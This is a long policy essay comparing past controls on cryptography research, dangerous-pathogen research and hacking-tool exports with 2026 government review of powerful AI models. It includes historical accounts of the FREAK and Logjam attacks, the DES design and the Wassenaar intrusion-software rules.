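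The NSA approved the grant that paid for the work on RSA because Rivest's proposal was too general for its reviewers to see where it would lead. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, an internal history treats this as a missed chance to stop RSA. RSA went on to secure most encrypted internet traffic, so blocking the grant might have done enormous harm.

### Classification as the main tool

Similar worries about Soviet spying soon extended to the rest of science. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson found that a significant amount of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little. The panel also concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken American security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

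President Reagan largely adopted this view in September 1985 when he issued NSDD-189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Under this directive, the results of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control over federally funded work, agencies were to use classification, and they were to decide before awarding the money whether it was needed. A scientist could therefore often find out at the start whether a project was secret, and decline it if it was. But agencies also had to review their grants periodically and could still classify work that was under way.

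Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was more suspicious. The directive barred restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and a covering memorandum to the Cabinet emphasised that agencies kept their powers under those statutes. The statutes included export-control law, so the directive did not settle what a cryptographer could publish.

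### From papers to code

By the 1990s the dispute had moved from papers to software. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had exported a munition without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

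The rules had become hard to defend by then. In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it, but that a floppy disk with the same code needed a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued after officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before it could do so, which gave Bernstein most of what he wanted without a binding appeal ruling.

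The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended in 1996 that officials gradually relax the export controls but not abolish them. The committee members with security clearances, who were the majority, concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without the classified details. Their conclusion addressed a problem that had troubled the study group in 1980.

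Foreign competition also weakened the case for controls. The NSA's history cites a study from March 1994 that counted some 1,952 encryption products developed and distributed in thirty-three countries. In January 2000 the US government let companies export most commercial encryption after a single technical review, and let programmers publish open-source encryption code if they notified officials.

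### The delayed cost

While the controls were in force, American companies could still export encryption if it was weak enough. The protocol that protects web connections, now called TLS, therefore included "export-grade" options, which limited certain keys to 512 bits. These options lost their purpose in 2000. Later versions of TLS dropped them and browsers stopped offering them, but many servers still supported them in 2015.

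In 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit this. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, describe the first, called FREAK. It requires an attacker who can intercept and change traffic between a browser and a website, and it works as follows:

1. The browser asks the website for an ordinary secure connection using RSA. The attacker intercepts the request and asks the website for an export-grade connection instead.
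2. The website replies with a weak 512-bit public key and signs it with its genuine identity.
3. The attacker passes this key to the browser. The browser never asked for it and should reject it, but a bug makes it use the weak key in place of the website's full-strength one.
4. The browser chooses a secret from which both sides will derive their encryption keys, and encrypts it with the weak key. The attacker has factored that key, so he can read the secret and complete the connection while posing as the website.

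Factoring a 512-bit key took hours, too long to do during a live connection. But many servers reused the same weak key for days, so an attacker could break it in advance. The researchers did this with keys from prominent websites, using computers rented from Amazon. Scans of the internet suggested that more than a quarter of secure web servers still supported the weak option, and most mobile browsers had the bug.

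The second attack, Logjam, exploits a flaw in TLS itself rather than a browser bug. It targets the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman invented, which relies on a large prime number. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular web domains were vulnerable, and that 82% of those used the same 512-bit prime. Nearly all the computation needed to break a connection depends only on the prime, so after a week of calculation for the shared prime, the team could break individual connections in about 70 seconds.

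The weak options existed only because of the export rules, but engineers had fifteen years to remove them, and FREAK also needed an ordinary programming mistake. The figures are for exposed systems, not actual thefts. Adrian and colleagues point out that the key sizes were meant to be breakable only by the NSA, and that two decades of better computers and algorithms brought them within reach of many others. The weakness was also not confined to foreigners, because Americans used the same software.

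### What secrecy did for DES

The best example in favour of secrecy is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the government adopted as a national standard in 1977. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds using a 56-bit key. IBM and the NSA kept the reasons for its design secret, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

In July 1990, Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, published a powerful new way to attack such ciphers. The attacker has the target encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. In each round DES mixes part of the key into the message with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit. If the attacker compares the two mixed messages, the key cancels out:

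(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker can therefore predict, without knowing the key, how the difference is likely to spread through the rounds. When the final outputs match the prediction, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key. Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The full sixteen-round version was much harder to break, since the best later version of the attack needed the target to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages.

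Coppersmith (1994) disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that he and the rest of the IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the cipher's internal lookup tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept quiet because the technique worked against many other ciphers, and publishing it would have reduced the American lead in codebreaking. From 1977 to 1990, the design protected DES users from an attack the public didn't know about.

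The NSA's share of the credit is less clear. Coppersmith says the agency gave technical advice but attributes the knowledge to IBM's own team. According to a passage quoted in an encyclopedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library, the NSA worked closely with IBM to strengthen the tables.

According to the same passage, the NSA tried to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise made DES 256 times easier to break by trial and error than a 64-bit version. Inman publicly denied in 1979 that the agency had weakened the cipher. He later acknowledged that the agency had wanted encryption strong enough to stop a company's competitors but not a determined country. By 1998, breaking DES no longer took a country's resources. That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group,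 built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

Secrecy also left other designers' ciphers vulnerable. From 1988, outside researchers used early forms of the same method to attack versions of FEAL, a cipher developed by the Japanese company NTT. NTT might have avoided the weakness if IBM had published what it knew, though weak foreign ciphers were an advantage from the NSA's point of view.

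### What intelligence did the controls preserve?

The NSA had serious reasons to worry about publication. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers it couldn't break, or learn that their existing ones were weak. American codes were also at risk, because the government kept encryption equipment in service for decades and new theory could shorten its useful life. Some of the agency's specialists nonetheless favoured doing nothing, because a public fight would encourage other countries to buy better equipment.

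Inman later judged that the losses were smaller than he had feared. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users took up the new cryptography more slowly than the agency had projected, so less of their traffic became unreadable. Good systems were available, he said, but "there was no demand" outside governments. Hellman added that people who do use strong encryption often make mistakes that let an intelligence agency in.

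This could mean that the controls were unnecessary, or that they worked. Demand may have stayed low partly because export rules and weak standards kept strong encryption out of the products that most people bought. To tell which, someone would need to know which messages the NSA read, what it learned from them, and how many it would have been unable to read under freer rules. The first two are secret, and even people with clearances can only guess at the third. The public record is somewhat unfair to the NSA because outsiders can't measure the benefit of the controls, but anyone with a network scanner could count the vulnerable servers in 2015.

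The agency also seems to have found ways to read traffic after the controls ended. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a state could break one widely shared 1,024-bit prime with about $13 million of special hardware, then read traffic on about two-thirds of private networks of one common type. They thought leaked NSA documents were consistent with such an attack but did not prove it. If they are right, publishing strong cryptography hindered the agency less than it had expected, because people used the cryptography badly.

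Inman later saw the balance differently, and said he would have asked how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet as an example of how weak private security can harm a country. Hellman also had regrets. He still thought most of his actions had been right, but he felt that at the time he had listened to his ego and looked for reasons to do what he already wanted to do.

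### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The American order of June 2, 2026 revives review before release by encouraging developers to submit powerful new models to the government for 30 days before making them public (Government Executive, 2026). Like the NSA's scheme, it relies on cooperation. The order's threshold is classified, which recalls Hellman's difficulty in 1977, when he wanted to stay out of sensitive areas and officials would not tell him where they were.

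Wallerstein thought voluntary review suited cryptography for reasons that rarely hold elsewhere. The field had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than a hundred papers a year, the NSA understood the subject because it used cryptography itself, and few papers caused problems. AI researchers now publish more than a hundred papers in a day, so trying to review them the same way would be hopeless. Reviewing models is more realistic, because only a few companies build the most capable ones. But today's government testers depend on those companies for access to the strongest systems, whereas the NSA was often ahead of the academics whose work it read.

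Controls on AI models can also be more effective than controls on ciphers, at least for a while. Nobody could recall RSA once thousands of people had asked for the report, whereas Anthropic could switch off its models after the June export order. But a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them, much as Zimmermann couldn't recall PGP.

The lesson of export-grade encryption partly applies to AI models that find software bugs. People in different countries run the same software, so if the US government keeps foreign defenders from using the best of these models, some flaws they would have found will stay unfixed on American computers too. But officials have a stronger reason to restrict these models than they had to restrict encryption. Encryption mainly protects its users, and the NSA complained that it protected the wrong people, whereas bug-finding models also help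 attackers.

The most important difference between cryptography and AI safety research is what researchers need. Cryptographers could work with published mathematics and an ordinary computer, so export controls on finished products left most of their research unrestricted. Much misalignment research needs the model itself, so controlling the product also restricts the research. NSDD-189 offers limited help because it covers federally funded research at universities and laboratories, and expressly distinguishes this from proprietary research, which makes up most of companies' work on frontier models.

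## What did security rules do to research on dangerous germs?

Biologists, unlike cryptographers, need material as well as knowledge. Someone testing an anthrax vaccine needs live anthrax, so rules about who may hold a germ affect research directly. American biologists have worked under such rules since 1997, and under changing limits on risky experiments since 2012. The rules on possession seem to have made research slower and more expensive, but they did not drive scientists away. The limits have been harder to work under, because scientists often couldn't tell which experiments they covered.

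### Restraint at Asilomar

The best-known case of scientists restraining themselves began in 1974, when a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford publicly asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. Nobody had the legal power to stop the work, but researchers seem to have respected the request.

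In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the experiments. Riskier work would need stricter containment, such as sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines the following year. The guidelines were still in use in August 2026, when NIH (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards but remove some of the bureaucracy for low-risk research.

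Asilomar succeeded under favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the halt was short, and regulators relaxed the guidelines as the early fears faded. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree on precautions against accidents, but it provides little evidence about whether they can manage deliberate misuse.

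### From plague by post to background checks

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a laboratory supplier. The supplier mailed them and became suspicious only when Harris called to complain about the delay. Police found the vials unopened in his car. No law prohibited him from possessing the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

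Congress passed a law in 1996, and from 1997 laboratories had to register before sending or receiving any of 42 "select agents", germs and toxins that could seriously threaten public health. Morse, who co-chaired the committee that designed the framework, recounts this history in *Pathogen Security* (2015).

In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American media offices and politicians, and the spores infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held anthrax, but the government's list covered only those that had shipped or received it since 1997. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, officials had thought about dangerous germs mainly in terms of laboratory safety and foreign weapons programmes, but after the attack they worried about terrorists too.

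Two laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules from shipping to possession. Laboratories had to register every select agent they held, and anyone handling one had to submit fingerprints and pass a government check. The laws barred fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes, and foreigners without permanent US residency who were nationals of countries that the State Department listed as sponsors of terrorism. This restriction on foreigners was much narrower than the one in the AI export order of June 2026. By the end of 2012 the government had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities.

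The checks were not well suited to preventing an attack like this one. Investigators traced the spores to a federal laboratory, and the FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an army scientist with authorised access to anthrax. He died in 2008, before any trial. *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents*, a 2026 review, treats the letters as a suspected insider crime and a reason for rigorous background checks. But a search for criminal convictions is unlikely to catch a trusted employee. Regulators later added continuing assessments, but only for staff working with the 13 agents they judged most dangerous. Until then they had applied the same controls to every agent on the list, which made research on the less dangerous ones needlessly difficult.

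It is hard to tell how much the rules improved security. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts, and investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments. The rules may have deterred thieves, or few people may have been trying to steal germs. Someone with microbiological training can also collect many select agents from nature, including anthrax, so locking up laboratory stocks gives only partial protection.

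Germany, by contrast, treated bioterrorism mainly as part of the wider problem of infectious disease and relied on safety laws that went back to 1900. These laws already required a state licence for anyone who wanted to work with dangerous germs, so Germany could control access without declaring an emergency.

### What the publication record shows

The fullest attempt to measure the effect on research came from Beatrice Dias, Leonardo Reyes-Gonzalez, Francisco Veloso and Elizabeth Casman at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2010 they published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the new laws. They removed papers the rules would not have affected, such as reviews, took funding figures from two databases of federal grants, and tracked who wrote papers with whom. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*,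 a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not a select agent.

Research on both select agents grew after 2002. Laboratories published more papers, new authors joined the field and more institutions took part, but each paper cost much more. Morse gives the number of papers per million dollars of funding, from which the last column follows:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper compared with before |
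|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, which the rules did not cover, also became more expensive. After dividing out that increase, the cost per paper was about 3.7 times as high as before the rules for anthrax and 1.5 times as high for Ebola.

Several feared harms did not appear. According to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), scientists did not leave the field en masse, no small group of "gatekeeper" institutions came to control it, and Army laboratories collaborated more than before. However, authors entered and left select agent research faster than before, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella*. Some of those who left may have been students who had finished their degrees.

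The effect on international collaboration was mixed. American and foreign scientists wrote more papers together on Ebola but fewer on anthrax. The anthrax decline was in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, which would be odd if the possession rules were the cause, since they affected this work least. Scientists may have become wary of the whole subject, or new American funding may have made foreign partners less necessary.

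The study can't show how much of the extra cost came from the rules, because the anthrax letters prompted both the new laws and a surge of funding. *Klebsiella* did not get a comparable surge, so it is a good control for rising prices but not for the effects of a sudden increase in funding on a small field. New teams need equipment and training before they can publish, and the later projects may not have been as good. Morse adds that the study did not account for a possible shift towards costly animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Counting papers also gives a working vaccine the same weight as a minor observation.

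Testimony from scientists makes it more likely that the rules caused some of the harm to research. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers reported spending research money on security upgrades. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, said in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that clearance to enter her highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998, but that newcomers later waited six to nine months just to start training in a less restricted one. Her team had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany that had been taken from an American soldier who died of the infection. Pandora Report (2018) describes losses that a count of papers would not show, such as abandoned projects and missed chances to train people.

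In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators still agreed that the government should regulate select agents, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules. Their complaints were mostly about details. For example, laboratories had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers, which is a poor way to track germs because they multiply.

### The bird-flu papers

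The select agent rules controlled germs but not what scientists wrote about them. In 2011 two teams' work on H5N1 bird flu forced the government to consider the writing too. H5N1 has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with American funding, altered the virus and found that it could then spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for people in flu research. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which changes health officials should watch for.

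Late that year the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. Health officials and scientists with a good reason to see the full version would get it privately. Flu researchers also agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days while governments debated what to do, but Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed only in January 2013.

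A system for sharing the omitted details privately was never set up. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, check them, and stop them passing the details on. Export law was another obstacle, because many of the people with the best claim to the details worked in Asian countries where the virus was circulating. American rules generally exempt published information, so leaving details out of a paper could make it illegal to send them to a foreign laboratory without a licence. Partial publication therefore risked keeping the findings from the people who were supposed to use them.

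In March 2012 the board met again to review revised drafts. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts that officials handed out the papers in person because a foreign government considered one of them too risky to post or email. Redaction was no longer an option, so members had to choose between publishing in full and not publishing at all. They supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, found the public-health argument compelling, but remembers sitting in the airport afterwards and wondering what would happen if he was wrong. The senior officials who argued for publication were hardly neutral, since they included Anthony Fauci, whose institute had paid for the research.

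Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. Dutch officials said that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export of dual-use technology under European law. He applied for a licence under protest, received it in April, and published in June. His institution then went to court, arguing that the law exempted basic scientific research. A Dutch court disagreed in 2013, partly because the experiments had a practical aim. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside because he already had his licence, and did not decide whether the research was exempt. Daniel Bernstein's case over encryption software had ended in much the same way.

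### Why accidents changed the argument

The risk of accidents turned out to be a better argument against the experiments than the risk of terrorists reading the papers, which was what the dispute had been about. In the summer of 2014, dozens of workers at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storage room. The public also learned that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public-health agency, had shipped out a dangerous flu virus by mistake.

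That year the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated the risk. Their data came from accident reports that laboratories had filed under the select agent rules, so the paperwork did have some scientific use. They found four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. For ten laboratories working for ten years, the chance of at least one infection is:

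1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 18%

Most infections might not spread. But suppose, for illustration, that one in ten led to a pandemic that killed a million people. Each laboratory would then cause 0.002 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 200 expected deaths a year, which few research projects could justify.

Fouchier thought such estimates ignored the extra precautions in laboratories like his, and put the risk at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. He seems far too confident, because this kind of calculation multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards as if they were independent. One error can bypass many of them at once, as happened with the CDC's mistaken shipment.

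Defenders of strict limits have other good arguments. A vaccine takes months to develop and longer to reach everyone, so a finding about a new virus can stay dangerous for much longer than a software flaw. Lipsitch also doubted the benefits of the research, because laboratory results can mislead the officials who rely on them. For example, a drug-resistant flu that spread around the world carried a mutation that had crippled an earlier strain in the laboratory. Imperiale estimated that only about a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest work. If rules could restrict only those experiments, they would block little research and might prevent a catastrophe.

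Kawaoka replied that his work had already been useful, for instance by showing that countries should stockpile bird-flu vaccines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, argues that policymakers worry too much about laboratories when far more dangerous viruses are evolving in "nature's gigantic lab". She may be right about the relative danger, but governments can't regulate natural evolution, and the risk from laboratories adds to the risk from nature.

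Lab accidents, like AI misalignment, can cause harm without anyone intending it. Background checks and secrecy do little to stop a careful scientist from making a mistake, and secrecy can keep others from learning from it.

### The projects caught in the pause

In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. People call this "gain-of-function" research, although virologists also use the term for many harmless experiments. Agencies could exempt projects urgently needed for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that his agency had exempted ten, five on flu and five on MERS, a coronavirus that had recently emerged in the Middle East.

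Nearly half of the stopped projects turned out to be worth continuing. Undark spoke to virologists who lost time on work they considered low-risk. Christopher Brooke's grant was on hold for a few months. Andrew Pekosz had to stop all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu, although he did not plan to create a new virus. He suspects that reviewers misunderstood the proposal. As with the June 2026 export order, officials found it easier to stop a broad category than to find the dangerous part of it.

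Fear of the rules affected more research than the rules did. In 2017, biosafety officers at the University of Pittsburgh brought police to Seema Lakdawala's laboratory to confiscate flu viruses that she had received in a weakened form. The FBI called her, and she hired a lawyer. She says the university eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous, while the university says it followed the proper procedures. Lakdawala now avoids experiments that might attract similar attention, even if they could matter for public health.

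The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and sent risky proposals to a committee whose members stayed anonymous. In February 2022, one team asked the NIH to fund research that would use a weakened version of the original Covid strain to study mutations that had already appeared naturally in the virus. Expert reviewers approved the science, but the NIH referred the proposal to the committee, which provided no template for the documents it wanted. The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. The team's leader, who spoke anonymously, said scientists had "no idea what's allowed and what's not".

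The Biden administration announced clearer rules in May 2024. They covered more experiments than before but, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), fewer than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Lipsitch gave them an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), and regretted only how little the public would learn about the risky projects. President Trump signed an order to replace the rules on May 5, 2025, the day before they were due to take effect.

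### From review to prohibition

Trump's order told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and promised a new policy within months. In September, Reason (2025) noted that the deadlines had passed without one. In the meantime, the NIH suspended 40 projects. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Officials also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection to altering a germ.

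The new policy finally came out in July 2026. Earlier rules had mostly sent risky projects to a special review, but the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for research that has any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and bringing back an extinct one. The ban applies to any germ, not just those on a list. If a project might produce one of these outcomes, a new independent body must confirm, within 90 days where practicable, that it falls outside the ban. The policy also bans funding for life-science research in "countries of concern".

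ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's summary, calls this "a single, clear standard" and says it should not impede publication. The standard is not very clear, because a footnote tells reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against possible harm. Deciding whether the ban applies therefore requires the kind of judgement the standard was supposed to replace. Lipsitch, who has wanted tighter rules for more than a decade, told *Science* that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (reproduced in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

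The penalties make the effects of this vagueness worse. A scientist who fails to recognise and report that an experiment has moved into a banned category can lose all federal life-science funding for up to five years, as can their institution. A sensible researcher therefore avoids experiments that come close to a banned category, and a university lawyer will recommend even more caution. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories were broad enough to weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

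The new review body was due by October 18, 2026, and guidance for universities by November 17. The 2025 suspensions continue until both are in place. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms this for its own grants. Some tuberculosis researchers have so far waited well over a year to learn whether their work will be classed as dangerous.

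Under the policy, scientists may still use federal money to design new germs on a computer, or to build software that does so, unless they work with a country or institution of concern. The ban applies once they propose to make the germ. This spares a great deal of harmless modelling, but the ban works only as long as the people who use such designs need federal money to make the germs. The White House plans to convene a group of agencies to monitor how AI changes biology.

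## What do controls on hacking tools and talks on cyber norms show?

People who defend computers need much of the same code as people who attack them. A researcher trying to convince a company that its software has a serious flaw often writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and a spy would write nearly the same program. Since 2013 governments have required licences for some of this work, collected its results for themselves and negotiated norms about it. This history resembles the current dispute over AI models that write exploits more than the history of cryptography or germs does.

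### A control aimed at spyware

The Wassenaar Arrangement has had 42 member states since India joined in 2017. They agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods that should need an export licence. They can change the list only by consensus, but each government decides how to apply it. In *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) point out that members cannot veto each other's sales, whereas members of a similar Cold War body could.

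During the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010, activists learned that governments in the region were using Western software to spy on dissidents. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts how Britain and France responded by getting two kinds of product added to the Wassenaar control list in 2013. The first, equipment for monitoring whole networks, caused little argument. The second was tools for breaking into an individual's phone or computer, which Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) calls "state trojans". The best known were FinFisher, from Gamma International, and Remote Control System, from the Italian company Hacking Team.

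The negotiators tried to describe these tools by what their code does. They defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts data or changes a program's normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside. Unfortunately, most serious exploits also make a program run outside instructions.

The control covered the platforms that create, operate or deliver intrusion software, but not the software itself. That fairly described what Hacking Team sold. But the control also covered the "technology" needed to develop intrusion software, which in export law includes know-how. A researcher who explained to a foreign company how an exploit worked might be exporting such technology.

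As with the bird-flu papers, the control exempted published information, so a researcher could post a flaw on the internet but might need a licence to tell a foreign manufacturer about it privately. This made coordinated disclosure legally riskier than publishing, which is the opposite of what most security officials would want.

Japan's version of the control soon led HP to withdraw from the November 2015 Mobile Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Japan that it sponsored. Researchers at the contest break into phones, and the sponsor buys the flaws and immediately passes them to the manufacturers. HP saw no practical way to get licences that quickly. Threatpost reported that HP had spent more than a million dollars on legal advice about Wassenaar, a figure HP would not confirm. HP had sponsored a similar contest that spring in Canada, where the rules were clearer, so some of the harm came from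 how each country applied the control.

The obstacle could also be overcome. HP's contest team later moved to the security company Trend Micro, and Zero Day Initiative's *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (2017) invited entries for a contest in Tokyo weeks before Wassenaar's members changed the wording.

### The American draft

The US Commerce Department proposed its own version in May 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence for every destination except Canada. It counted "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. Officials would by default refuse a licence for any product that had or supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. They could also demand the relevant source code.

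The bureau estimated that an application would take 58 minutes, but admitted that it did not know the rule's overall effect. It asked companies whether the draft would hurt legitimate research and how many deemed-export licences they would need for foreign colleagues. The law did not require this consultation, because rules on military and foreign affairs are exempt from the usual procedure. Without it, the draft might have taken effect before officials understood the problem.

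The draft US rule drew almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters thought the rule covered far more than intended, burdened harmless transactions and "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". EFF (2015), a digital rights group, objected that the draft went well beyond what Wassenaar required. Britain's version, for example, did not restrict vulnerability reporting.

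Some of the critics supported controls on spyware. In joint comments, EFF and other rights groups documented abuses that surveillance exports had made possible and suggested ways to narrow the rule. Privacy International also supported action against these exports, but found no strong and clear protection for research in the draft. The dispute was therefore mostly about drafting, unlike the encryption dispute, in which the two sides disagreed about the aim.

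Officials first tried to explain the draft by publishing answers to 32 frequently asked questions, which led to more objections. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to industry representatives that the United States would not implement the control, according to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). She said the government would try to get it removed from the Wassenaar list.

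### How long did the repair take?

By then the other members had put the control into their own laws, so an American refusal to apply it did not help researchers in Japan or Germany. Any change needed every member's consent. In June 2016 the American delegation took on two outside experts, Iain Mulholland and Katie Moussouris, the creator of Microsoft's first programme of rewards for reporting flaws, but it still failed to win agreement on a change that December.

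The experts had more success in 2017, when they could point to real emergencies. That May, the WannaCry worm spread around the world, and defenders in different countries had to send one another the malicious code to work out how to stop it. Moussouris argues in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that licensing could have delayed this response for days or weeks. She told CyberScoop, in *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s latest language is making security researchers very happy*, that "ninety percent of the work" was negotiating definitions. Governments disagreed, for example, on whether "technology" included source code.

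In December 2017 the members agreed to three main changes:

1. The control on software and equipment now covers products for the "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase than the original "operation" and "communication".
2. The control on technology no longer applies to vulnerability disclosure or to the response to a cyber incident.
3. Products that only provide ordinary software updates are exempt.

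The second change matters most for research. It depends on why someone shares the information, because the same exploit may help a defender or an attacker. Moussouris said that arms-control officials dislike such exemptions because they are easy to get around. For example, a spy can claim to be reporting a flaw. The negotiators accepted that risk but added a note preserving each government's right to check whether exporters were following the rules.

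Repairing the international text took four years, including about 18 months of work with outside experts. The United States then took almost four more years to write its own rule, which it issued in October 2021 and finalised in May 2022. In the meantime, researchers elsewhere worked under the flawed wording, and some Americans censored themselves even though their country had never adopted it. Ruohonen and Kimppa note that the members made the 2013 changes without much prior public discussion. Consulting a few incident responders at that stage would probably have taken much less time than repairing the text afterwards.

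The fix was also incomplete. Symantec, a security company, still thought the definition of intrusion software was far too broad. Hinck doubted that the exemptions would help legitimate security tools used for other purposes, such as testing a client's network.

The American rule deals with some of these cases through a licence exception that covers most countries. The rule is stricter about customers in countries such as China, and strictest about their governments. Microsoft objected that it would have to check whether a foreign researcher was acting for a government before talking to them. Nextgov's *Why Commerce Went Against Microsoft on Rule to Control Cyber Exploits* (2022) reports that the Commerce Department agreed companies would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because governments could otherwise obtain the tools through intermediaries. The department's worry was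 reasonable, though Microsoft's was somewhat overstated for ordinary flaw reports, because the exemption for sharing technology in vulnerability disclosure applies regardless of who receives it.

There is less evidence that the control stopped repressive governments from buying spyware. The European Union had intrusion software on its control list from 2015, but Hinck describes further revelations of European companies selling such tools to Middle Eastern rulers. A government that wanted the sale could still license it. In November 2021 the United States tried a more direct method that avoids having to define dangerous code, restricting exports to a named company, the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group.

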